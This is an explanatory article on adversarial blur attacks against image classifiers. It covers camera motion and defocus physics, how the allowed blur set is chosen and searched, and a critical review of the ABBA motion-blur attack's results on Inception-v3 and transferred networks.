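# Adversarial Motion Blur and Defocus Blur: Attacks, Training and Tests on Real Blur

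## How cameras blur images and how blur becomes an attack

An adversarial blur attack searches for a blur that makes a computer vision model give a wrong answer while the picture still looks like an ordinary photograph. The model might be a classifier, which labels a whole picture, or a tracker, which follows an object through a video. Earlier attacks mostly added faint noise to the pixels. Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) made the first motion blur attack in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*. They argued that such noise rarely occurs in nature, while cameras produce motion blur all the time. A harmful blur could therefore occur without an attacker. The attack also suggests a way to protect models, by training them on the worst blurs a search can find. Whether this helps with real camera shake and focus errors, and how much it lowers accuracy on sharp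 pictures, is still disputed, and the answer depends a good deal on how cameras blur images.

### Motion blur

A camera sensor collects light for as long as the shutter is open. If the scene moves across the sensor in that time, each pixel collects light from several points of the scene in turn and records their average. The usual formula, which *SloMoDeblur* (2025) applies to smartphone pictures, is an integral over the exposure time $T$:

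$$B = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T F(t)\,dt$$

Here $F(t)$ is the sharp image that falls on the sensor at instant $t$, and $B$ is the blurred picture. In software, the integral becomes a plain average of sharp frames. *SloMoDeblur* averages 30 consecutive frames of video shot at 240 frames per second, which gives an exposure of 1/8 of a second. If a nearby object moves very fast, the gaps between frames appear as steps in the blur.

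This average uses uniform weights, so each frame, and thus each instant of the exposure, counts equally, as with steady motion and an ordinary shutter. An attacker working in software can weight the frames unequally, which a photographer with an ordinary shutter cannot do.

When the whole image shifts together, averaging the frames amounts to a convolution with a blur kernel. The kernel is the set of weights with which neighbouring pixels are averaged to make one blurred pixel, and the weights normally sum to one, so that the picture keeps its overall brightness:

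$$B(i,j) = \sum_{u,v} k(u,v)\, I(i-u,\, j-v)$$

Take a bright vertical line on a black background, and let the image slide sideways over three pixels during the exposure. Each position gets a third of the time, so the kernel is a row of three weights of 1/3:

$$\begin{bmatrix}0&0&90&0&0\\0&0&90&0&0\\0&0&90&0&0\end{bmatrix} * \begin{bmatrix}\tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}0&30&30&30&0\\0&30&30&30&0\\0&30&30&30&0\end{bmatrix}$$

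The line is now three times as wide and a third as bright. If the image had slid up and down instead, a long line would have changed only near its ends, because it would have moved along its own length. The same amount of motion can therefore erase a feature or leave it intact, depending on the direction, so direction is one of the things an attacker can search over.

In a real photograph, the kernel is the point spread function, the image a camera forms of a single point of light. For motion blur, that image is a streak along the path of the movement. *Pixel-Wise Motion Deblurring of Thermal Videos* (2020) interprets each kernel weight as the length of time a pixel collected light from a given point of the scene. If the hand holding the camera pauses halfway through a jerk, the pause therefore leaves a bright spot in the streak. Using one kernel for the whole picture is a simplification.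 A car driving past a parked one needs its own kernel, and a camera that rotates about the lens axis blurs the corners more than the centre.

Hand shake is mostly rotation. Turning the camera by a small angle $\Delta\theta$, in radians, shifts the image by about $f\,\Delta\theta$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. *Optical stabilization*, a draft textbook chapter, derives the blur of a hand-held shot from this relation. For example, a camera turning at 2 degrees per second during a 1/15-second exposure rotates by 0.133 degrees, or 0.00233 radians. With a focal length of 4,000 pixels, this produces about 9 pixels of blur.

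Those inputs are realistic. *Camera motion and mobile imaging* (Xiao, Pincenti and colleagues, 2007) measured hand shake with gyroscopes and found effective speeds of 2.18 degrees per second for a digital still camera, 4.39 for a phone held in two hands and 5.95 for a phone held in one. For exposures under a tenth of a second, steady motion in a straight line described the shake very well. A phone's viewfinder needs at least 15 frames per second to look smooth, which limits each exposure to 66 milliseconds, or about 1/15 of a second (*Mobile Computational Photography*, 2021). At the one-handed speed, the same calculation gives a streak of 28 pixels. Streaks lengthen with both speed and exposure time (*Image as an IMU*, 2025), so they get longer in dim light, which requires longer exposures. Stabilisers that shift the lens or the sensor against the shake cancel much of this blur, but they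 cannot correct blur caused by a moving subject.

### Defocus blur

A lens brings light from one distance to a sharp point on the sensor. Light from a nearer or farther point spreads into a disk, the circle of confusion, which then serves as the blur kernel. For an idealised thin lens its radius is

$$r = \frac{A}{2}\cdot\frac{f}{D}\cdot\frac{|D-P|}{P-f}$$

Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021) give the equation in this form in *Natural & Adversarial Bokeh Rendering via Circle-of-Confusion Predictive Network*. $A$ is the diameter of the aperture (the opening that admits light), $f$ the focal length, $D$ the distance from the lens to the object, and $P$ the distance at which the lens is in focus. An object at $D = P$ has no blur. Doubling $A$ doubles the blur at every other distance.

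Suppose a 50 mm lens at f/1.8 is focused at 2 m and the object is at 4 m. The f-number is the focal length divided by the aperture diameter, so $A$ is 50/1.8, or 27.8 mm. The formula then gives a blur radius of 13.9 × (50/4,000) × (2,000/1,950), or about 0.18 mm. As the object moves away toward infinity, the radius levels off at only twice that, 0.36 mm. An object in front of the focus distance already has a 0.36 mm blur radius at 1 m, and the blur keeps growing as it comes closer.

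Levin, Fergus and colleagues, in *Image and Depth from a Conventional Camera with a Coded Aperture*, calibrated a Canon 50 mm f/1.8 lens. They locked its focus at 2 m, moved the camera back from a flat test pattern in 10 cm steps until it was 3 m away, and worked out the blur kernel at each step. A perfect disk is a fair first approximation of these kernels, but the blades of the partly closed aperture made them pentagonal, diffraction added ripples, and the kernel changed slightly from the centre of the frame to the sides.

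On a sensor 36 mm wide that records 6,000 pixels across, a blur radius of 0.18 mm is about 30 pixels, which anyone would notice at full size. Image classifiers, however, commonly take inputs only 224 pixels wide. Shrinking the whole picture to that width, a factor of about 27, reduces the radius to about 1 pixel and a 9-pixel hand-shake streak to a third of a pixel. Resizing therefore removes much of the real blur from the model's input, though it removes less if the system first crops a small object out of the full-size frame. It also means that a 10-pixel streak applied directly to a 224-pixel picture corresponds to a streak of about 270 pixels in the original photograph, which is a great deal of shake.

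### What blur removes, and what researchers already knew

Averaging neighbouring pixels destroys fine detail but preserves broad shapes. If a row of pixels has the values 0, 90, 0, 90, 0, 90, averaging each with its neighbour turns every pixel into 45 and erases the stripes. The same averaging changes only one pixel in a single broad edge, such as 0, 0, 0, 90, 90, 90. In signal processing, blur is called a low-pass filter because it weakens high frequencies, meaning rapid changes from pixel to pixel, and lets slow changes through.

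Researchers knew that ordinary blur hurts classifiers before anyone searched for the most harmful blur. Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested four networks on 10,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell markedly in all four networks, even at moderate blur. In one case, blurring with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) kernel with a standard deviation of 2 pixels changed a network's prediction from "Persian cat" to "toy poodle". Dodge and Karam tentatively attributed the drop in accuracy to the networks' reliance on texture, which blur removes.

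Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, used kernels closer to a camera's: disks for defocus and random curved paths for hand shake. They measured the top-5 accuracy of the network VGG-16, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's five most likely labels. VGG-16 scored 90.88% on sharp pictures, 69.02% with camera shake and 60.97% with a defocus disk of radius 8 pixels. The blur was applied to pictures whose shorter side was 384 pixels. At that size, the 4 m object above would have a blur radius of just under 3 pixels, and VGG-16 scored 88.06% at radius 2 and 81.48% at radius 4. So an everyday focus error lowers accuracy by some points, but far less than severe blur does.

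Image size affected accuracy on blurred pictures as much as the camera calculations suggest. When Vasiljevic and colleagues enlarged the pictures to 512 pixels after blurring them, accuracy at a blur radius of 8 dropped to 22.52%, though accuracy on sharp pictures barely changed.

They also found that a little further training on a mixture of sharp pictures and defocus disks of several sizes brought the radius-8 score back up to 87.01%, while the score on sharp pictures stayed at 90.59%. This training involved no search for difficult blurs, and any method that needs more computation has to beat its result. However, accuracy on horizontal motion streaks 8 pixels long fell from 83.32% to 80.66%, so training on defocus alone does not protect against straight-line motion.

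The standard test of this kind is ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it, applying 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to ImageNet's validation pictures. Four of the types are blurs: defocus, motion, zoom and frosted glass. Researchers report the results next to clean accuracy, which is accuracy on the original sharp pictures. A network that makes fewer errors on sharp pictures may not improve by the same proportion on blurred ones. ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as the older AlexNet on sharp pictures, but 75% as many under defocus blur and 78% as many under motion blur. Because software made all of these blurs, a good score is only indirect evidence of how well a network handles real blur.

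### From average blur to worst blur

ImageNet-C measures average performance over corruptions that are chosen without regard to the model being tested. An attack searches for the worst case for one particular model. The result is an adversarial example, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as a modified test sample that resembles the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chooses. In most work on blur, the attacker needs only a wrong prediction, not a specific one.

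The usual method of search is gradient ascent on the loss. The loss $J$ is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label; training pushes it down, and an attacker pushes it up. Let $b_\theta(x)$ be picture $x$ after a blur with parameters $\theta$, which for a straight streak are just its length and direction. The attacker blurs the picture, runs the model $f$, and computes the gradient, which tells how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Then comes a small step uphill:

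$$\theta_{t+1} = \Pi_\Theta\big(\theta_t + \eta\,\nabla_\theta J(f(b_{\theta_t}(x)),\, y)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Theta$ is the set of blurs the attacker may choose from. The operation $\Pi_\Theta$ moves any blur outside this set back to its edge. The attacker repeats the step until the model's answer changes or the step budget runs out. Gradient ascent can get stuck at a local maximum, so a failed search does not prove that no harmful blur exists.

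An attack that uses the target model's gradients is called a white-box attack. NIST uses the term more broadly, for attacks by someone with full knowledge of the system, and says the main reason to study them is to test a system against the worst case. An attacker without that access can build an adversarial example on a different model and try it on the target. When the example also works on the target, this is called attack transfer.

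Adversarial training turns the search into a defence. For each training picture an inner search looks for the blur with the highest loss, and an outer loop then adjusts the model's weights $w$ to lower the loss on that blurred picture:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\theta\in\Theta} J\big(f_w(b_\theta(x)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the training pictures. If a random draw from $\Theta$ replaces the inner maximum, the formula describes ordinary training on blurred pictures, much as Vasiljevic and colleagues did it. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every step of the inner search requires another pass through the model.

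All this applies to noise as well as blur, with one difference. A noise attack adds a value $\delta$ to the pixels and keeps it small with a norm limit, $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$. In the most common version, no pixel may change by more than a few levels, often 8 out of 255. The limit is a proxy for whether a person would notice anything odd.

The usual norm limit on pixel changes is a poor test of whether blur looks natural. Spreading a white line one pixel wide over three pixels lowers its centre by 170 levels, about twenty times the usual limit, yet the result looks like any shaky photograph. A faint speckle can stay within the limit even though no lens or movement would produce it. Guo and colleagues therefore limit the blur kernel instead, requiring its weights to sum to one and capping how many can differ from zero. Even with these limits, when they gave each pixel its own kernel,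 the attack succeeded very often but the images looked noisy again. For an attack to look like a photograph, the limits must also make neighbouring pixels blur in related ways, as they do in a camera when they share a movement or a lens.

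## Choosing which blurs the attacker may use

Before running an attack, researchers must define the allowed blur set, which contains every blur the attacker may use. If the set is very broad, the search will fool the model on most pictures, but perhaps only with blurs that no camera makes. A model tested on a very narrow set can pass and still fail on an ordinary shaky photograph whose blur was left out. The sets in use have anywhere from one free parameter to more than a million.

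### From one kernel per pixel to one radius

The loosest choice gives every pixel its own blur kernel, as Guo and colleagues did in the version of their attack that produced noisy-looking images. A 299 × 299 image then has 89,401 kernels. If each kernel has 15 weights that must sum to one, 14 of them determine the last, so the attacker controls 89,401 × 14 = 1,251,614 numbers. With large enough kernels, this set contains almost any real blur, including several objects moving in different directions and defocus that grows with distance. The drawback is that it also contains many blurs that aren't realistic.

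Take a row of four pixels that brightens steadily from left to right, and let each kernel cover a pixel and its immediate neighbours:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Lowest possible output | 40 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Highest possible output | 60 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| One possible attack | 50 | 50 | 90 | 90 |

*Verification of Neural Networks against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2024) points out that an output pixel can reach the darkest or brightest value in its neighbourhood, because a kernel may put all its weight on the pixel with that value. Mixed weights give every value in between, and the kernel chosen for one pixel does not restrict the choice for the next. The attack in the last row changes the pixels by +10, −10, +10 and −10, as a noise attack might. The only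 difference from ordinary noise is that these kernels cannot change a perfectly flat patch of sky, since an average of equal values is the same value.

Now let all four pixels share one kernel, with weight $a$ on the left neighbour, $b$ on the pixel itself and $c$ on the right neighbour. The two middle outputs become

$$40a+60b+80c = 60+20(c-a), \qquad 60a+80b+100c = 80+20(c-a)$$

Both pixels brighten or darken together by the same amount, so the attacker can no longer darken one and brighten the other. On a longer ramp, every pixel away from the ends would change by that amount too. The attacker now has only two free numbers to set for the whole row, however long it is.

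Guo and colleagues apply this sharing by region. A separate network outlines the most prominent object, and the object and the background each get one kernel and one two-dimensional shift. Each region therefore needs 14 numbers for the kernel and 2 for the shift, or 32 in all. The attack makes 15 copies of each region, each moved a little further along a straight line, and averages them using the kernel's 15 weights. This can represent a car crossing a still street, or a camera that follows the car while the street streaks past, but not rotation, an approaching object, or legs that swing while the body moves steadily. A single photograph also doesn't show the scenery behind the object. The formula adds the two shifted cut-outs, which leaves a dark gap where they separate and too much light where they overlap. Sharing makes the images look more natural but lowers the attack's success rate.

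A traced camera path derives the blur of the whole picture from one movement. Carbajal, Almansa and Musé (2025), in *Blur2seq*, average warped copies of the sharp picture, one for each position of the camera, and weight each copy by the share of the exposure the camera spent there. If the camera only rotates, three angles $(\theta_x,\theta_y,\theta_z)$ determine each warp:

$$H = K\,R(\theta_x,\theta_y,\theta_z)\,K^{-1}$$

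$R$ is the rotation and $K$ holds the camera's focal length and image centre. With 15 instants, the path has 45 numbers, more than the 32 of the two-region attack, but it is still more constrained because every streak in the picture has to fit the same hand movement. The model also covers roll (rotation about the lens axis), which a single shared kernel cannot represent. It does not cover subjects that move on their own. If the camera also shifts sideways, the model works only for a flat or distant scene, because otherwise nearby objects blur more than far ones.

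Many researchers instead generate the camera path from a few settings. Sayed and Brostow (2020), in *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection*, objected that ImageNet-C contains only straight-line motion blur. They simulated a camera with random acceleration, inertia and occasional jerks, and produced 180,000 kernels covering three kinds of shake and five exposure lengths. *DeblurGAN* (2017) draws random paths similarly, whereas an earlier project used 73 straight-line kernels. Both methods turn each path into a single kernel for the whole picture, so they lose the effect of camera roll.

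A straight streak needs only a length and an angle. It fits the hand shake that Xiao and colleagues measured in short exposures, but it can't represent motion that bends or pauses. Guo and colleagues restricted their attack to straight streaks when they wanted blur that a moving camera could reproduce. They fixed all the weights at 1/15 and gave the object and background the same shift, which reduced the number of parameters from 32 to two. Other kinds of blur also need few parameters. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests radial and rotational blur alongside vertical and horizontal streaks, each with a kernel size or a few geometric settings.

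The smallest set for defocus is a disk with one radius, which suits a flat subject at the wrong distance from the camera. A scene with depth needs a different radius at each distance, and a real lens adds the pentagons and ripples that Levin and colleagues measured. If the camera is known, its maker may supply a better blur formula. *veriFIRE* (2026), a study of a wildfire detector, uses the sensor manufacturer's formula, whose four parameters are two offsets, the spread of the blur and the intensity of the target.

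### What each limit prevents

The weights must sum to one, or an attack could succeed by changing the brightness instead of the blur. They must also be non-negative, because light can only add to a pixel's brightness and negative weights sharpen the image. Brückner and Lomuscio give a sharpening kernel with 2 in the centre and −1/4 on each of the four nearest neighbours, which sums to one. At a vertical edge between 0 and 90, it produces −22.5 on the dark side and 112.5 on the bright side. This creates a halo, whereas a blur would soften the edge. A softmax function enforces both rules by turning any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one.

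Without a cap on kernel size, an attacker could average the entire picture into a uniform grey. A person couldn't recognize the result either, so we would learn nothing from the model's failure. Guo and colleagues cap the number of nonzero weights, but this does not limit how far apart the averaged pixels are, so the attack also needs a cap on displacement.

Guo and colleagues set a generous displacement cap. In their main experiments, each region may shift by up to 40% of the picture's size, or about 120 pixels out of 299. Spread over that distance, the 15 copies are 8 pixels apart, enough to turn a thin line into a row of separate lines. Guo and colleagues report that loosening either cap raises the success rate but makes the images visibly worse, so they chose these values as a compromise. The displacement cap applies to horizontal and vertical shifts separately, so a diagonal streak can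 be 1.4 times as long as a horizontal one. They found the attack most successful at around 45 degrees and attribute this mainly to the way the cap works.

Hardware limits can give a firmer figure. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attack in which sound vibrates a camera's stabiliser. It caps the displacement at 3% of the image width, because the mechanism that moves the lens reaches its stop at about that point. That would be about 9 pixels in an image 299 pixels wide.

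The rule that the kernel's largest weight must be at its centre stops the attacker from shifting the picture instead of blurring it. A kernel whose only nonzero weight is an off-centre 1 moves the picture but leaves it sharp. Such shifts matter most in tasks that depend on position. Sayed and Brostow found that kernels starting at the centre and extending away from it push the blurred object out of its labelled box, so the detector trains on wrong labels.

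The centre rule does not cure the noise problem, though. In the four-pixel row it halves each pixel's range, but the attack shown there needs only half the weight on a neighbour and remains legal. It also forbids some real blurs. Bouzidi and colleagues model the vibration as a sine wave of amplitude $\alpha$, for which the weight at distance $x$ from the centre is

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{\alpha^2-x^2}}$$

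The movement slows before each turn, so the picture spends 41% of the exposure in the outermost fifth of its path and only 13% in the middle fifth. This produces a double edge, with the most weight at the ends. Sayed and Brostow's alternative would allow this blur. They shift each kernel until the average position of its nonzero points is at the centre, which removes the overall displacement without restricting the blur's shape. This seems the better rule for motion.

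### Searching the set

An attacker can try nearly every blur of a kind that has only one to three parameters. If streaks are at most 15 pixels long, turning the longest one by 7.6 degrees moves its ends by one pixel. At that spacing, 24 angles cover all directions, and with 15 lengths this makes 360 blurs to test. The size of a square averaging kernel must be a whole number, so a search can include every size up to a chosen limit. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) checks every size up to the width of the picture, which means 298 cases for a width of 299 pixels. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With ten values per parameter, three parameters give 1,000 combinations, and the 32 parameters of the two-region attack give $10^{32}$.

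Gradient search scales far better, since one backward pass through the model gives the slope for a million kernel weights at once. It is almost the only option for the per-pixel and per-region sets. But it can do surprisingly badly when there are few parameters. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, attacked classifiers by rotating pictures up to 30 degrees and shifting them by up to about 10% of their size. They compared 200 gradient steps with a grid of 775 combinations and with the worst of ten random draws. The table gives the remaining accuracy on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes.

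| Search | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (original pictures) | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| Gradient, 200 steps | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid | 2.80% | 31.42% |

Ten random guesses found more failures than 200 gradient steps. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss and found many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that grid search finds the most failures.

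Accuracy figures alone can sometimes show that an attack's search is weak. One of Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet models, trained on random rotations and shifts, scored 65.96% on the original pictures and 66.05% under the gradient attack. An attacker who can leave a picture unchanged should never raise a model's accuracy. The grid search cut the same model's accuracy to 32.90%.

These experiments didn't involve blur, which may smooth out some of the peaks because it averages over many positions. But the angle of a streak is a similar parameter to the angle of a rotation. Gradient searches over blur can also stall at the start. A streak centred on a pixel spreads equally in both directions, so the slope of the loss with respect to the streak's length is zero when the length is zero, and a search that starts from the sharp picture may never move. Bouzidi and colleagues run 150 gradient steps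 on three parameters (horizontal amplitude, vertical amplitude and phase), starting each at the bottom of its range. With so few parameters, a coarse grid search could check the result with little computation. With more parameters, the search can be checked by restarting it from several random blurs. If the runs end at very different losses, the search is unreliable.

Grids and random draws can both miss harmful blurs. A grid misses those between its points, which shows when a finer grid finds more failures. Random draws miss rare ones. If 1% of the allowed blurs fool the model on a given picture, ten draws have a 10% chance of finding one and a hundred draws have a 63% chance. If the success rate keeps rising as more draws are added, it has not yet reached the worst case.

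Both methods need only the model's outputs, so they also work when the attacker has no gradients. If each query takes a lot of time or money, the attacker can choose queries more carefully. *Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), the source of the sound attack that Bouzidi and colleagues simulate, uses Bayesian optimisation to tune the blur against the object detectors of autonomous vehicles. This method builds a statistical estimate of the objective from the blurs tried so far, then tests a blur where the estimate is promising or very uncertain. The estimate becomes poor when there are many parameters or few queries. If random draws do equally well with the same number of queries, the estimate is not guiding the search.

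## Attacking a photograph with motion blur

The motion-based adversarial blur attack (ABBA) gives the object and background separate movements. In *ABBA*, an early version of their *Watch out!* paper, Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) start from a single sharp photograph. Since a still picture doesn't record how anything moved, the search can choose the movement.

### How the search works

The network that outlines the object, PoolNet, produces a mask $S$ that equals 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. If $\theta_o$ and $\theta_b$ are the total shifts of object and background, copy $i$ of the picture $I$ has moved by $i$ of $N$ equal steps:

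$$C_i = T_{i\theta_o/N}(S\odot I) + T_{i\theta_b/N}\big((1-S)\odot I\big)$$

Here $T$ moves a picture by the distance in its subscript and $\odot$ multiplies two pictures pixel by pixel. The blurred picture is a weighted average of the copies:

$$B(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} k_i^{\,r(p)}\, C_i(p)$$

The label $r(p)$ tells whether pixel $p$ belongs to the object or the background, so each region has its own list of weights. The search then looks for the weights and shifts with the highest loss:

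$$\max_{k^o,\,k^b,\,\theta_o,\,\theta_b} J\big(f(B),\,y\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|k\|_0\le\epsilon,\quad \max k = k_{\text{own}},\quad \|\theta\|_\infty\le\epsilon_\theta w$$

As in the last section, each list has at most $\epsilon$ nonzero weights, with the largest at the pixel's own position, and the horizontal and vertical shifts are at most a fraction $\epsilon_\theta$ of the picture's width $w$. The weights in each list also sum to one.

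The search starts from the sharp photograph, with no shift and all the weight on one copy. In each round it runs the model on $B$ and computes $g(p)$, the change in loss for a small rise in the brightness of pixel $p$. The chain rule turns this into a gradient for each weight:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial k_i^{\,r}} = \sum_{p\in r} g(p)\,C_i(p)$$

A copy therefore gains weight if it is bright where extra brightness would worsen the model's prediction. Suppose the object is a single pixel of brightness 90 on black, and it appears at positions 1, 2 and 3 in three copies. Let $g$ be −0.01, −0.02 and 0.04 at these positions.

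| Weights on the three copies | Resulting pixels | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (sharp) | 90, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 30, 30, 30 | 1.2 |
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 45, 0, 45 | 2.25 |

Skipping the middle position nearly doubles the gain, but it produces two ghost images instead of a streak. In practice, requiring equal weights lowers the success rate on the network Inception-v3 from 65.3% to 36.4%.

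The gradient for a shift depends on how brightness changes along the direction of movement, so edges that cross that direction contribute to it and flat areas do not. ABBA computes this gradient with a spatial transformer, an operation that shifts a picture by any fraction of a pixel and passes gradients back through the shift.

In the first round all the copies coincide, so moving weight from one to another does not change the image, and only the shifts have a useful gradient. As the formula is written, every copy moves, including the one that carries all the weight, so the search can leave its starting point. If the streak were centred on each pixel instead, the search could stall there.

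ABBA uses the update rule from MI-FGSM, a standard noise attack. MI-FGSM adds each new gradient to a running total and steps in the direction of the total's signs. The running total steadies the search, and Guo and colleagues chose the rule because it tends to produce examples that also fool other models. Their released code implements the rule by replacing one routine in Foolbox, a library of attacks.

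### How far the picture may move

Guo and colleagues ran 10 rounds with at most 15 nonzero weights and a maximum shift of 0.4, or about 120 pixels in a 299-pixel picture. They give step sizes of 0.04 for the weights and 1.5 for the shifts, but the two look swapped. A shift step of 1.5 would exceed the 0.4 limit in the first round, whereas ten steps of 0.04 reach it exactly. If they are swapped, a region moves about 12 pixels per round and reaches the limit only if it moves in the same direction every time.

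ABBA searches for only ten rounds from one starting point. Engstrom and colleagues found that 200 gradient steps could miss most of the harmful rotations and shifts, so ABBA's success rates are best read as lower bounds on the share of photographs that some allowed blur would make the model misclassify.

The 120-pixel blur is far longer than hand shake produces. On a phone whose pictures are 4,000 pixels wide and whose focal length is also 4,000 pixels, the one-handed shake that Xiao and colleagues measured gives a 28-pixel streak at 1/15 of a second. Shrinking the picture to 299 pixels shortens that streak to about 2 pixels. To smear the small picture by 120 pixels, the phone would have to turn about 22 degrees during the exposure, which would take more than three and a half seconds at the speed of ordinary one-handed shake.

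Blur from a moving subject comes closer to the attack's full shift. A car that passes 10 m away at 50 km/h travels 0.93 m in 1/15 of a second, which leaves a streak of about 28 pixels in the small picture. An exposure of 0.29 seconds would lengthen the streak to 120 pixels. Such pictures exist, but they are mostly taken at night or blurred deliberately. A successful attack may also use less than the full shift, and the rule about the largest weight makes the displaced copies fainter than the original.

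### Results on Inception-v3

The test pictures come from a 2017 competition on adversarial examples and use ImageNet's classes. Guo and colleagues made every blur in the following table using the gradients or outputs of Inception-v3, then tested the same pictures on other networks. TI-DIM, the strongest noise attack they tested, tunes the noise over shifted and resized copies of the picture so that the noise depends less on one network's details.

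| Attack | Inception-v3 | Three ordinary networks | Six defended networks | Three feature-denoising networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk defocus | 30.0% | 11.1–18.8% | 12.9–18.3% | 30.9–31.1% |
| Gaussian blur | 34.7% | 18.4–26.1% | 16.9–23.8% | 35.6–35.9% |
| ABBA, object only | 21.0% | 4.2–7.0% | 4.9–10.5% | 18.4–19.1% |
| ABBA, background only | 30.9% | 10.1–12.9% | 0.5–1.2% | 43.5–45.5% |
| ABBA, one motion for the whole image | 62.4% | 28.8–34.1% | 28.4–43.8% | 61.1–62.4% |
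| ABBA, full attack | 65.6% | 29.7–33.5% | 31.0–48.7% | 64.2–65.6% |
| ABBA, one kernel per pixel | 89.2% | 65.5–71.2% | 63.1–72.5% | 79.6–82.1% |
| MI-FGSM noise | 97.8% | 46.4–47.7% | 6.9–20.5% | 39.0–44.6% |
| TI-DIM noise | 98.5% | 61.3–75.2% | 36.8–47.1% | 40.0–45.8% |

With full access to the target, noise clearly works better than blur. The noise attack MI-FGSM fails on about 2% of the pictures, while the full ABBA blur attack fails on about 34%. Per-pixel kernels close most of this gap, but they do so by producing something close to noise, as the four-pixel example in the last section showed.

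ABBA's lead over the two simpler blurs is harder to judge. Guo and colleagues set the standard deviation of the Gaussian blur and the size of the defocus disk to 15, to match ABBA's 15 weights. But a disk 15 pixels wide reaches only 7 pixels from its centre, while ABBA's 15 copies can spread over 120 pixels. Some of the extra success must come from this longer reach rather than the search. The published comparison doesn't include a control that would separate the two effects by drawing shifts and weights at random from ABBA's allowed blur set.

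Blurring only the object or only the background works poorly. Even if the two attacks had succeeded on entirely different pictures, their combined success rate would have been at most 51.9%. Blurring both regions fooled the networks on 65.6% of the pictures, so at least 13.7% of the pictures required blur in both. The networks evidently draw many of their clues from both the object and the background, and one sharp region is often enough for a correct answer.

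Moving the object and background separately raises the success rate on Inception-v3 by only 3.2 points over a single movement for the whole picture. When Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other networks (Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and Xception), the gain was 6.4 to 8.2 points. The single movement therefore keeps most of ABBA's effectiveness, without needing a mask or leaving dark gaps and bright overlaps along the object's edge, and it is more relevant to camera shake.

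Letting the search choose the direction also helps, since full ABBA beat every fixed direction tested. Looser limits help more. With up to 50 weights and shifts up to the full width of the picture, success on Inception-v3 rose to 94.8%. At that setting, an object may slide out of the frame, and a person might not recognise it either.

### Showing the same pictures to other networks

ABBA's pictures fool ordinary networks other than the source network less often than noise attacks do, but transfer about as well relative to their success on the source network. Over the twelve pairs of ordinary networks that Guo and colleagues tested, ABBA's success rate on the other network was 44% to 62% of its rate on the source network. For MI-FGSM, a noise attack, the range was 47% to 75% over nine pairs. When a simulated camera replayed ABBA's movements, the pictures fooled the other networks only 10%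 to 15% of the time.

The results differ on the six defended networks in the table's fourth column. Three were trained on adversarial noise made with other networks. The other three ranked high in the 2017 competition: one removes noise from the image before classifying it, one resizes and pads the image at random, and one combines several networks with a set of image changes. Full ABBA beat six of the seven noise attacks on all six networks. It beat the seventh, TI-DIM, on two networks and lost to it on four, twice by less than half a point.

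Plain Gaussian blur, which has only one adjustable number, also beat MI-FGSM's carefully tuned noise on all six. For example, it fooled the noise-removing network on 16.9% of the pictures, compared with 6.9% for MI-FGSM. The most likely reason is that the defences were specific to noise. They cut MI-FGSM's success rate from about 47% on the ordinary networks to between 7% and 21%, but reduced Gaussian blur's little or not at all. This is good evidence that a network can resist noise without resisting blur.

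Background-only ABBA fooled these six networks on about 1% of the pictures, compared with 10 to 13% on ordinary networks. It did worse than even a Gaussian blur of the background, which had a success rate of 8.7 to 13.1%. Nothing about the defences would explain such a low figure, and that row of the table may contain an error.

The transfer figures are highest in the last column, which covers three networks. Two have layers that smooth noise out of their internal signals, and the third is an ordinary design trained on adversarial noise. Guo and colleagues report 64.2 to 65.6% for ABBA on these networks, against 35.6 to 35.9% for Gaussian blur. Taken at face value, these figures mean the search adds almost 30 points over Gaussian blur, compared with 7 to 11 on the ordinary networks.

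These success rates are suspiciously close to those on Inception-v3 itself, which are 65.6% for full ABBA and 34.7% for Gaussian blur. An attack's success rate normally falls by about half on a network it was not made for. Guo and colleagues tested twelve variants of blur, and for nine of them the rate on each of the three networks is within three points of the rate on Inception-v3.

The match could arise if the count included only pictures that had already fooled Inception-v3 and the three networks got nearly all of those wrong. Such a high error rate would be surprising for mild blurs. Even when Gaussian blur covered only the object, it fooled Inception-v3 on 13.6% of pictures and two of the three networks on 13.9%. A mistake in preparing the blurred pictures for these networks would also produce the match.

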